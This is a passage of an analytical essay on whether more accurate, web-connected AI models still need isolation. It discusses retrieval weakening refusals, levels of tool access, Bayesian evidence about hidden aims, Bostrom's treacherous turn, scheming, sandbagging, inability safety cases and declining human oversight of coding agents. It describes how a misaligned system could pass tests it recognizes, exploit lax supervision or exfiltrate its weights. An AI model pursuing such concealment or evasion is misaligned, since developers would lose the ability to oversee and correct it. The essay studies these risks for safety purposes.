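Yu and colleagues tried to restore safety by instructing the agents to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check their answers afterwards. They conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the loss of safety, but their figures are somewhat more encouraging. The refusal rate rose in 50 of the 60 combinations, though it returned fully to its original level in only two. On XSTest with the Agno web agent, Qwen's rate recovered from 0.55 to 0.77, and Gemma's from 0.78 to 0.93, close to its original 0.98. For GPT-4o-mini with the Wikipedia agent, however, the prompts lowered the XSTest refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.76. A developer could expect such prompts to recover part of the loss in most cases, but could not rely on them.

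The team also tested whether the amount or the quality of the retrieved text caused the fall in safety. With Llama and Wikipedia, a single document caused most of the fall, and retrieving many more added little. A better search method raised the share of relevant documents among the first five results from 16.8% to 49.7%. Safety did not get worse, and it improved slightly on some measures. On 250 harmless prompts, web access did not significantly change the safety score.

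These results suggest that accuracy itself does not weaken refusals. Adding retrieval improves accuracy and reduces refusals, but improving the retrieval does not necessarily reduce refusals further. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that an instruction to search and summarize leads the model to treat the request as a task to complete instead of judging whether to help, but they did not test this directly.

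Yu and colleagues compared Gemma models of four sizes with and without the Wikipedia agent, and found that refusal rates fell less in larger models. On XSTest, the rate fell from 0.99 to 0.68 for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, but only from 1.00 to 0.94 for the largest, with 27 billion. On SafeArena, however, the largest model's rate still fell from 0.91 to 0.70. They also tested Operator, an OpenAI product that could use a browser on its own. Its refusal rate on XSTest was 0.79, compared with 0.97 for their baseline without tools. The problem therefore extended beyond small experimental agents, although none of these figures can be applied to the models of late 2026.

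*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, May 2026), a follow-up, found a similar effect with newer methods and more models. It tested eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages. Nobody had planted instructions in the pages, so this was not prompt injection. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the models' compliance by 25% on average, compared with no retrieval. The harmful content came from the models, not the pages, which suggests that the retrieved text weakened the models' refusals rather than simply supplying missing information.

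Nawal and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when a page was relevant to the request. Retrieval is useful because it supplies relevant pages, so developers cannot remove the problem just by withholding them. A second paper, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), reports that a model's written refusal is only partly linked to its decision to use a tool. A written refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model has not acted.

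### Refusals and hostile aims

Both sets of experiments contradict the general idea that a more accurate AI system is a safer one. But refusal tests measure how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful, which Shah and colleagues would class as misuse. A model that complies is doing what its user wants, though not what its developer wants. If training fails to make the model refuse, that is an alignment failure in a broad sense, but it does not show that the model has its own aims or would try to escape a sandbox.

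The uncensored version of Qwen refused only 6% of the XSTest prompts because somebody had altered it to be compliant, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was hostile. A system with hostile aims could refuse every prompt, since helping a stranger commit fraud might do nothing for those aims and refusing would make the system look safe. The fall in Qwen's refusals is therefore weak evidence that it had become more likely to work against its makers, and Llama's better answers are likewise weak evidence that it had become less likely to.

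The lost refusals matter more for *C*, which in the condition given earlier is what a developer gives up by isolating a model. If access to outside documents makes a model more accurate but also more willing to help with fraud, a developer who withholds that access gives up less than the accuracy figures alone suggest. This applies only if the developer withholds the documents themselves. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama an index of Wikipedia, its refusal rate on XSTest fell from 0.97 to 0.68. Cutting off the live web would not have prevented that drop, because a company can store such an index on its own computers.

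## How much isolation the accuracy gains cost

The third premise of the argument from better accuracy is that developers had to give up isolation to get more accurate answers. That is true only if the access that improves answers also lets a system do harm outside its sandbox. Often it doesn't, as when a developer copies an encyclopaedia into the sandbox.

### Reading and acting

To answer a question correctly, a model needs to read (take in information without trying to change anything outside) and sometimes to calculate. It rarely needs to act, which means changing something outside, for instance by sending an email, filling in a form or editing a web page.

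OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its advice on Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, treats reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to it, because an attacker might be able to see the side effects of writing. The page advises against write actions, even in trusted apps, unless the administrator can rule that out. Reading also carries some risk, because it brings sensitive data into the conversation.

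Several levels of access lie between a model with no tools and one that operates its user's browser:

| Level of access | Accuracy it can add | Outward channel it opens, besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | None beyond what training gave the model | None |
| Stored document collection | Facts the model never learned or misremembers, if someone has stored them | None outside the developer's own computers |
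| Cached web index | The same, over far more pages and with fairly recent facts | Queries to the company that runs the index |
| Live read-only browsing | Today's facts, rarely visited pages, any public address | Queries and page requests to outside computers |
| Code execution without a network | Exact calculation, tested programs, searches through stored files | None by design, but the model can probe the sandbox for flaws |
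| Full browsing with accounts and forms | Pages behind a login | Messages, purchases, edits and anything else the account permits |

The levels aren't strictly ordered by isolation. Code execution without a network opens fewer intended channels than live browsing, but it gives a capable system more tools to use if it tries to escape. Code execution can also be a way to read documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes an agent that searches a stored collection with command-line tools instead of a search engine. Adding a network connection makes code much harder to contain. The model that tried to reach AISI's own testing systems did so by running code on an outside service.

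### How far a fixed collection goes

Researchers who study search agents often use fixed collections of documents because the live web changes, so experiments on it can't be repeated exactly. To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with 1,266 questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find online. OpenAI's o3 model looked for pages that supported each answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to work out the answers, and kept 830 questions. Distracting pages added from Google searches brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

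GPT-5 answered 55.9% of these questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a better search method. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% correctly with the better method, but 93.5% when the team gave it the right documents. Its main difficulty was finding documents already in the collection, and a live connection would not have helped with that.

Search methods have since improved. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, gave models short, relevant snippets and let them read more of a document when they needed to. With this method, GPT-5.4 answered 94.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller model, scored 4.6% without tools and 80.1% with the method, with no access to the live web.

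These scores overstate how well fixed collections work, because Chen and colleagues built theirs around the questions and made sure it contained the answers. In tests by Vuong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% when searching six million Wikipedia articles and 68.4% when searching a general collection of 553 million web documents. They used different questions for each collection (232 for Wikipedia and only 57 for the largest), so the difference between the two scores is not purely an effect of size.

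The largest collection, ClimbMix, is a better test because Nvidia assembled it to train language models, not to answer these questions. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol with and without access to it. With access, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 85.0% on 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and from 70.4% to 90.1% on a set of questions that often ask for complete lists. On two easier sets, it rose from 86.8% to 94.1% and from 89.7% to 94.6%. Sol still got 34 questions wrong with search, but it answered 32 of them correctly when given the relevant documents.

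But Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept only questions whose evidence they could verify in ClimbMix. They kept 80 of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus and changed more than half of those. Strict checking and a basic search method explain some of the losses, but the team also found that a collection of this size can lack facts as simple as a person's month of birth. The 85.0% is therefore the accuracy to expect when the collection holds the answer, which it won't for every obscure question a user might ask.

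*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares a stored collection with live search. The collection, CompactDS, has 639 million documents and runs on a single machine with 456 GB of memory. On exam-style questions in subjects from law to physics, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 48.3% without retrieval, 51.3% with Google Search and 55.1% with CompactDS.

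If *A*₀ is a model's accuracy without retrieval, *A*ₛ its accuracy with a stored collection and *A*ₗ its accuracy with live search, then the share of the live-search gain that the stored collection keeps is

(*A*ₛ − *A*₀) / (*A*ₗ − *A*₀).

For Llama the share is 6.8/3.0, or more than 200%, because the stored collection raised accuracy more than the live web did. Lyu and colleagues also tested a stronger model, QwQ 32B. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 58.1% to 63.1% with either source, so the share is 100%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 94.0% with Google and to 93.2% with CompactDS. The share there is 73%, but the two results differ by only four problems.

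The comparison was somewhat unfair to Google. Many of the pages it found would not open, and Lyu and colleagues filtered its results more strictly to remove leaked exam questions. On one test the filter lowered the score with Google from 46.4% to 42.8%, but even the unfiltered score was well below the 53.1% with CompactDS. A bigger limitation is that the answers to exam questions rarely change, which suits a stored collection. We can infer little from the result about questions whose answers do change.

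### Searching a copy of the web

Several companies now offer a compromise, in which the model searches saved copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI also gives developers a cache-only setting, but live access is the default, according to its *Web search* documentation. AWS's *Web Search* says that Amazon's search and page-fetching tools use a snapshot of the web inside Amazon's own systems by default. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also searches a cached index by default in its standard sandbox modes, according to Daniel Vaughan's independent guide, *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026).

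OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode to stop prompt injection from leaking users' data, not because it suspected its own models. But if the mode keeps a deceived model from sending data to an outside website by browsing, it also keeps a misaligned one from doing so.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes what users lose without live access. Cached search can miss the latest information, little-visited sites, and pages that require a login or change for each visitor. ChatGPT can't fetch a page OpenAI hasn't saved, even if a user asks for it specifically. OpenAI also doesn't promise to refresh its saved copies on any schedule.

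A recent saved copy can still correct stale training data, though. The chatbot that names last year's phone as the top model would probably get the answer right from a page saved last month. Questions about this afternoon's share price or whether a train is running late need a live source.

Other tasks can't be done with a copy of the web because they require action. Booking the train means submitting a form, and answering an email means sending one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's own browser, and says this makes it a more valuable target for attackers. Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's agent mode. It also disables Deep Research, which writes long reports from many sources, so users lose some help with reading as well as with actions.

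The third premise is therefore true for recent facts and for many obscure ones, and mostly false for settled knowledge. Isolation also rules out agents that can book and buy, and that loss belongs in *C*, the usefulness a developer gives up. But it isn't a loss of accuracy, since being able to buy a train ticket doesn't improve a model's knowledge of trains. Comparing a model with web search to the same model without it, as Fan and colleagues did, also exaggerates what a developer loses through isolation. A developer who wants to cut off the live web can usually offer a cached or stored copy instead, and loses only the difference between the two.

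### What WebGPT could do on the web

WebGPT had live access to the web, but could do very little with it. At each step the model received a text summary with the question and part of the current page, and had to reply with one of a few commands. These let it search Bing, follow a link, find or quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop. The software ignored any other reply, but counted it towards a limit of 100 actions. No command let the model fill in a form, log in or post.

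Nakano and colleagues explain that a model that could use web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it stumbled on this trick during training, without anyone showing it how, reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, would probably make the trick more common. Judges who relied on the references would then see a well-supported answer, so letting a model act on the web could raise its measured accuracy while making it less truthful.

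Nakano and colleagues considered the risk of WebGPT exploiting such side effects very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it was nowhere near capable enough to find a way to do more. They acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system might, but the source they cited for this was a science-fiction novel, which suggests how remote the possibility seemed in 2021. In the earlier condition, *r* was close to zero, because isolating a model that could do so little harm would have prevented almost none.

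They did not expect this to last. Much more capable models could pose much more serious risks, so they argued that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which raise an early alarm when a model tries to exploit its access.

The original safety argument for WebGPT relied on its list of commands and on the model's weakness. A later developer could give a stronger model the same list of commands, but the argument from weakness would no longer apply. Neither part of the argument depends on accuracy. WebGPT gave more truthful answers than GPT-3, but Nakano and colleagues did not offer that as a reason to trust it with the web.

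### Limits of read-only access

Even a system that can only read has some effect on the outside world. Under the web's technical standards, requesting a page should change nothing important, but on some websites following a link can log a user out or delete something. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that opening a page also tells the website which address the agent asked for, and websites commonly keep a record. Live read-only browsing therefore gives an agent a limited way to send information out. A cached index largely closes off this route, because requests go only to the company that runs the index. Developers who need live search can at least keep secrets away from it. OpenAI advises developers to run public web searches and lookups in private records as separate requests.

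Caching gives less protection against harmful text coming in. A saved page can contain the same planted instructions as a live one, and OpenAI warns that these can still change ChatGPT's behaviour in Lockdown Mode, which only blocks data from leaving. A collection that a developer has chosen and checked is safer, since strangers cannot add to it later. It isn't completely safe, because ordinary web pages with no planted instructions weakened refusals in experiments by Nawal and colleagues.

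Chalmers worried about incoming text for a different reason. He thought a superintelligence could learn enough about people from it to manipulate them. This is now a weak objection to letting language models search stored collections, because a model that has already trained on much of the web learns little more about human psychology by searching it. ClimbMix is itself training material, and Lyu and colleagues designed CompactDS to match the breadth of training data. Recent pages are a greater concern, since a model could learn from them about its own developers and the tests they run.

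A system's answers are the hardest channel to close, because even an oracle with no tools can influence the people who read them. Better accuracy may increase that influence. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's citations made its answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to trust automated systems too much. The more often a system is right, the less reason its users have to check it, and the more damage a rare deliberate falsehood could do. Disconnecting the system from the network doesn't reduce this risk, so a developer would have to restrict what the system may answer or have someone check its answers before anyone relies on them.

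## Whether fewer errors are evidence about a misaligned system

The fourth premise of the argument from better accuracy is that fewer errors reduce the risk that isolation was meant to address. One could defend this premise by treating a falling error rate as a sign that the system has no hidden aim, meaning a goal that its developers don't want and that it conceals from them. Whether this defense works depends on how a system with a hidden aim would behave if given a search engine.

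### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier under the first. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a system has a hidden aim, and *E* something its developers observe. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *H* after the observation:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

If *E* is equally likely under both hypotheses, the two likelihoods cancel and the probability stays where it was.

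Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a system has a hidden aim. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Chance with a hidden aim | Chance without one | Probability of a hidden aim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall with search, equally often under both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.0% |
| Errors fall with search, slightly less often with a hidden aim | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4.5% |
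| Errors fall with search, slightly more often with a hidden aim | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5.3% |
| Clean result on a test the system recognizes | 0.97 | 0.99 | 4.9% |
| Clean result on a test the system cannot recognize | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.6% |

Of the three rows about search, the first is the most plausible for ordinary factual questions. A system with a hidden aim benefits from correct answers as much as any other system does, and it usually gains nothing by ignoring a good source. The second row allows for the occasional question on which it would rather mislead the user. The effect could also go the other way, as in the third row, if the system took extra care over its answers because people give accurate systems more access. None of the studies of search tested such a system, so we can't tell from them which row is right.

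A developer can learn much more from a test of conduct. For example, testers might leave confidential files where an agent could copy them, with no sign of monitoring. If half of all systems with a hidden aim would copy them, a clean result nearly halves the probability that this system has one. A second clean result would halve it again, to 1.3%, but only if the two results were independent. A system that holds back in one such test will probably hold back in a similar one.

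The test loses most of its value if the system recognizes that it is being tested, because a system with a hidden aim would then pass almost as often as one without. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing experimental evidence that models can distinguish testing from real use. Developers therefore can't assume that a clean result belongs in the last row of the table rather than the row above it.

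### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story about people who draw the wrong lesson from falling error rates. AI systems gradually take over the running of trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the AI's errors of judgment. Some people call for tighter regulation, while others want smarter systems with more common sense. Industry builds the smarter systems and accidents become rarer. The public concludes that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and has the statistics to support this.

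Meanwhile, researchers are testing a more general machine intelligence in a sandbox. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position to argue, because earlier alarmists were wrong, the trend is clear, large industries and many scientific careers depend on further progress, and the sandbox results are as good as they could be. The researchers let the system out, and disaster follows.

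Bostrom concludes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this change a treacherous turn. A system cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to succeed.

People in the story make two mistaken inferences. The public draws conclusions from cars and drones about a very different kind of system, although the accidents were genuine errors and the cars had no aims to hide. Developers make a more modest inference of this kind when they base their expectations of a new model partly on experience with earlier ones, as Anthropic does in one of its risk reports. The researchers test the right system, but it would have behaved well in the sandbox whether or not it was hostile. They treat their result as if it belonged in the fifth row of the table, when it belongs in the fourth.

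Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. A system might accept being shut down if it expected its programmers to give its successor similar goals. It might even malfunction deliberately, in a way that reassured the engineers who examined it and led them to trust the next system more.

In another variant, the system has nothing to conceal at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it can do this only by being helpful, pleasant and profitable. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A disguised test before that point would not help much, because the system would pass honestly while its goal and its makers' goals still called for the same behaviour.

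### Objections

If training shapes a model's accuracy and aims together, a more accurate model is also more likely to have good aims, and the fourth premise is partly right. Barnett takes a related view of GPT-4 in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepts that its apparently ethical nature could be fake, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as many other learned properties do. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that AI systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

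This objection has some force for improvements that come from training. It is much weaker for a search tool that a developer attaches to a finished model, because the tool doesn't change whatever aims the training produced. Even for training, results on the MASK benchmark suggest that accuracy and honesty are only loosely connected, since more computation reliably made models more accurate but not more honest. Barnett relies mainly on GPT-4's behavior, which is better evidence about its aims than its score on factual questions.

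A second objection is that real systems may be bad at concealment. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They note that a system whose goals vary from one conversation to the next poses a more limited threat. They also expect scheming to be much easier to detect in a system that can only reason in text people can read. When an aim is harder to conceal, a scheming system is less likely to pass a test, so a pass is stronger evidence that the system is not scheming.

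In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought leading systems were close to being able to reason in the way needed to hide their motives, but that dedicated overseers could still easily follow that reasoning. The 2026 international report cites experiments in which models learned to disguise their plans to cheat on tests, which weakens the objection that systems can't yet hide their motives. That objection supports tests of conduct more than error counts, because a system that is very bad at hiding its motives can still look up a date correctly.

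The third objection is the most awkward for Bostrom. If good behaviour, an odd malfunction and a willing shutdown are all compatible with a treacherous turn, it's hard to see how a system could show that it isn't planning one. This makes the argument difficult to test, and it would apply equally to a harmless system.

One answer is that such an argument gives no reason to be more worried either. If good behaviour is equally likely with and without a hidden aim, then seeing it leaves a 5% probability of a hidden aim at 5%. Anyone who puts the probability at 50% needs other reasons, such as a view about what training rewards.

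Researchers can also look for evidence other than behaviour. Balesni and colleagues suggest that researchers might find ways to check a model's internal workings for signs that it is trying to tell fake opportunities from real ones. If such a method worked and found none, that would be evidence against a hidden aim. They also suggest identifying features of training that have produced scheming before and checking that a new model's training lacks them. But they consider such arguments too immature to be the main basis of a safety case.

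On this view, good behavior by today's models is still some evidence that they are aligned, though how much depends on their abilities. If a model is too weak to plan a deception, its good behavior is probably genuine. But that doesn't show how a model with similar training would behave once it could plan one.

### Reliability and long plans

Error rates are weak evidence of whether a system has a hidden aim, but they affect what it could achieve if it had one. Serious harm would usually take many steps. If each step of an *n*-step plan succeeds independently with probability *q*, the whole plan succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. A 50-step plan succeeds about 8% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. The calculation is the same whether the plan is to move a company's records to a new database or to copy the model's own parameters to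 an outside server.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate *s*:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*q*).

A system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps when each step succeeds 95% of the time, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The feasible length grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the error rate per step (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026). An improvement from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks about ten times as long feasible, even though it barely changes the score on a test of single questions.

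The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption often fails. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Earlier mistakes in the input made models more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

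Results on more realistic tasks are less clear. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR, which measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take people. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data well. If the chance is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the task length an AI can manage 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can manage half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

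Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves behind this conclusion can't establish it, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose agents have a 90% chance of success per hour on half the tasks of each length and a 50% chance on the other half. They would succeed at 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. If the chance were 70% per hour on every task, they would succeed at only 49% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with time even though it is constant within every task.

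Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. When Zhao applied this method to an earlier release of METR's data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. With a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

The dispute matters for forecasts of very long tasks, but a more reliable system gets further either way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs, found that success fell as tasks got longer, unless the task was trivial for the model. The *q*ⁿ pattern fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed near-perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly.

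The assumption that one mistake ruins everything is too strict for ordinary programming, where an agent can read the error message and try again. It fits a secret plan better, since a mistake that somebody notices may end the plan. Unreliability therefore provides some protection against a misaligned system, and every improvement removes some of it. Search improves reliability where a step depends on a fact, such as which version of a program has a known flaw. In the earlier condition, *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, better reliability leaves *p* roughly unchanged but raises *r*, because isolation prevents more harm when the harmful plan would otherwise have worked.

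### Safety arguments that rest on inability

Developers sometimes rely on this protection openly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting, and it can rest on the claim that the system is too weak to do so. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual form of this inability argument. Specialists work out how the system or its users could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them. They then design easier "proxy tasks" that any system capable of carrying out those strategies could also do. If the system still fails after training on these tasks, the developer concludes that it could not do serious harm even without restrictions.

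Balesni and colleagues show where this fits by splitting the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes).

Inability arguments are meant to show that the first or third factor is small. The fourth premise depends on fewer errors reducing the second factor, but greater reliability more directly increases the other two. If a proxy task takes fifty steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the overall success rate from 8% to 61%. The inability argument then fails, even though the system's aims may not have changed.

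Even an 8% success rate is reassuring only if the system gets few attempts. Twenty independent attempts would give it about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures and stopped it from trying again.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an argument that a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 is unable to deliberately sabotage the code of a company called Robot-Corp. Sabotage would require both stealth at the level of the best people and basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running), and the paper claims the agent does not have both. This part of the case is expected to be dropped for future versions. The paper also lists sandbagging, where a model adjusts its test performance to influence whether its developers deploy it, as a possible weakness.

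*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because someone might supply the missing information in its input. The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind show that a model lacks both abilities. A developer who relies on a model's ignorance of its surroundings therefore has to consider what the model could retrieve, including from the company's own files.

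Unreliability also helps testers, because a system that often makes mistakes will struggle to keep up a pretence through a long series of tests. Anthropic's risk report lists "limited reliability on complex tasks" under the model's inability to undermine its alignment assessment. As models become more reliable, developers have less reason to trust the tests and less protection if the tests are wrong.

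### Less supervision

Higher reliability also gives people less reason to check a system's work. If mistakes fall from one output in ten to one in a thousand, reviewing for honest errors is rarely worth the time, so it makes sense to review less. But the same reviews were also a check on misaligned conduct, which may not have become rarer.

Data from 2026 show that people supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, many through its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience,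 however, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a fair reading, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. But stepping in works best for problems that are visible while the agent is running. A user who waits for signs of trouble will catch an agent stuck in a loop more easily than one quietly doing something it shouldn't. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

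Experts also delegate more per prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt led the agent to take about five actions when it came from a novice and 12 when it came from an expert. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One participant interviewed for that study complained that following an agent too closely turned the user into a "maintainer of AI". The interviews suggest that oversight varies with trust, risk, time pressure and task complexity.

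When people do review each action, they often do it badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and at one point replaced the text of a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The decline during a session could come from tiredness as much as from trust, but few testers refused the command even early on. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests.

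Poor supervision can cancel out the protection that unreliability gives. Let *e* be the chance that a misaligned system makes a revealing slip at any step, and *d* the chance that an overseer notices it. The system gets through *n* steps undetected with probability (1 − *e* × *d*)ⁿ. If it slips in 5% of steps and its overseers notice every slip, it gets through fifty steps about 8% of the time. If they notice only one slip in five, it gets through about 61% of the time, the same as if it slipped in 1% of steps and they noticed every slip.

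Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because relying on automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns other kinds of automation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a similar finding from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, that more autonomous agents are harder to oversee casually and that users are tempted to oversee them less.

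An automatic check doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it was equally effective throughout a session. But it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review important changes to live systems. A sandbox limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists two ways for users to avoid constant approval requests, using a sandbox or turning the requests off. It describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability.

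## The view that AI failures will mostly be accidents

A hidden aim is dangerous only if the system pursues it consistently enough to make progress toward it. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to fail mostly through mistakes that differ each time. If they are right, few failures will look like steps in a plan, and making systems more reliable will remove most of the danger. The fourth premise of the argument from better accuracy, that fewer errors reduce the danger isolation was meant to address, would then be nearly true, even if mistakes and misalignment are distinct in principle.

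The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein proposed this view in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). People who fear that an AI told to make paperclips will pave the Earth with factories assume that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", so that everything it did served one goal. Yet humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, and their behaviour is inconsistent and often self-defeating. Sohl-Dickstein asked five people to rank 60 living things, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. The rankings show only what eleven people thought, but they suggested that researchers could test whether AI models become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

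### Measuring the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran that test, with Sohl-Dickstein as senior author. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual outputs and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

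error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the correct output is 0. A model that always outputs 2 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 2 and −2 equally often also has an average squared error of 4. But its outputs average 0, so it has no bias and its error-incoherence is 1. Averaging many outputs could correct the second model's error but not the first's.

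Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave the same finished model the same task at least 30 times. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They worked on several kinds of task:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** These came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge from which the team used 5,700 questions. Each question ran with ten different sets of worked examples, three times each. The team measured error by comparing probability distributions over the answers, and squared error gave similar results.
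- **Programming.** The models tried to fix 500 real software faults from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The team recorded which automatic tests the code passed on each attempt.
- **Questions about safety.** These asked, for example, how the model would react to being disconnected. When the team removed the answer options there was no target to measure bias against, so they measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied.

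On all of these, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the team split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the incoherence. Some questions may have more answers that a long argument can make plausible.

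The results for model size are less clear. Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters became more accurate on every group of MMLU questions as they grew. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy.

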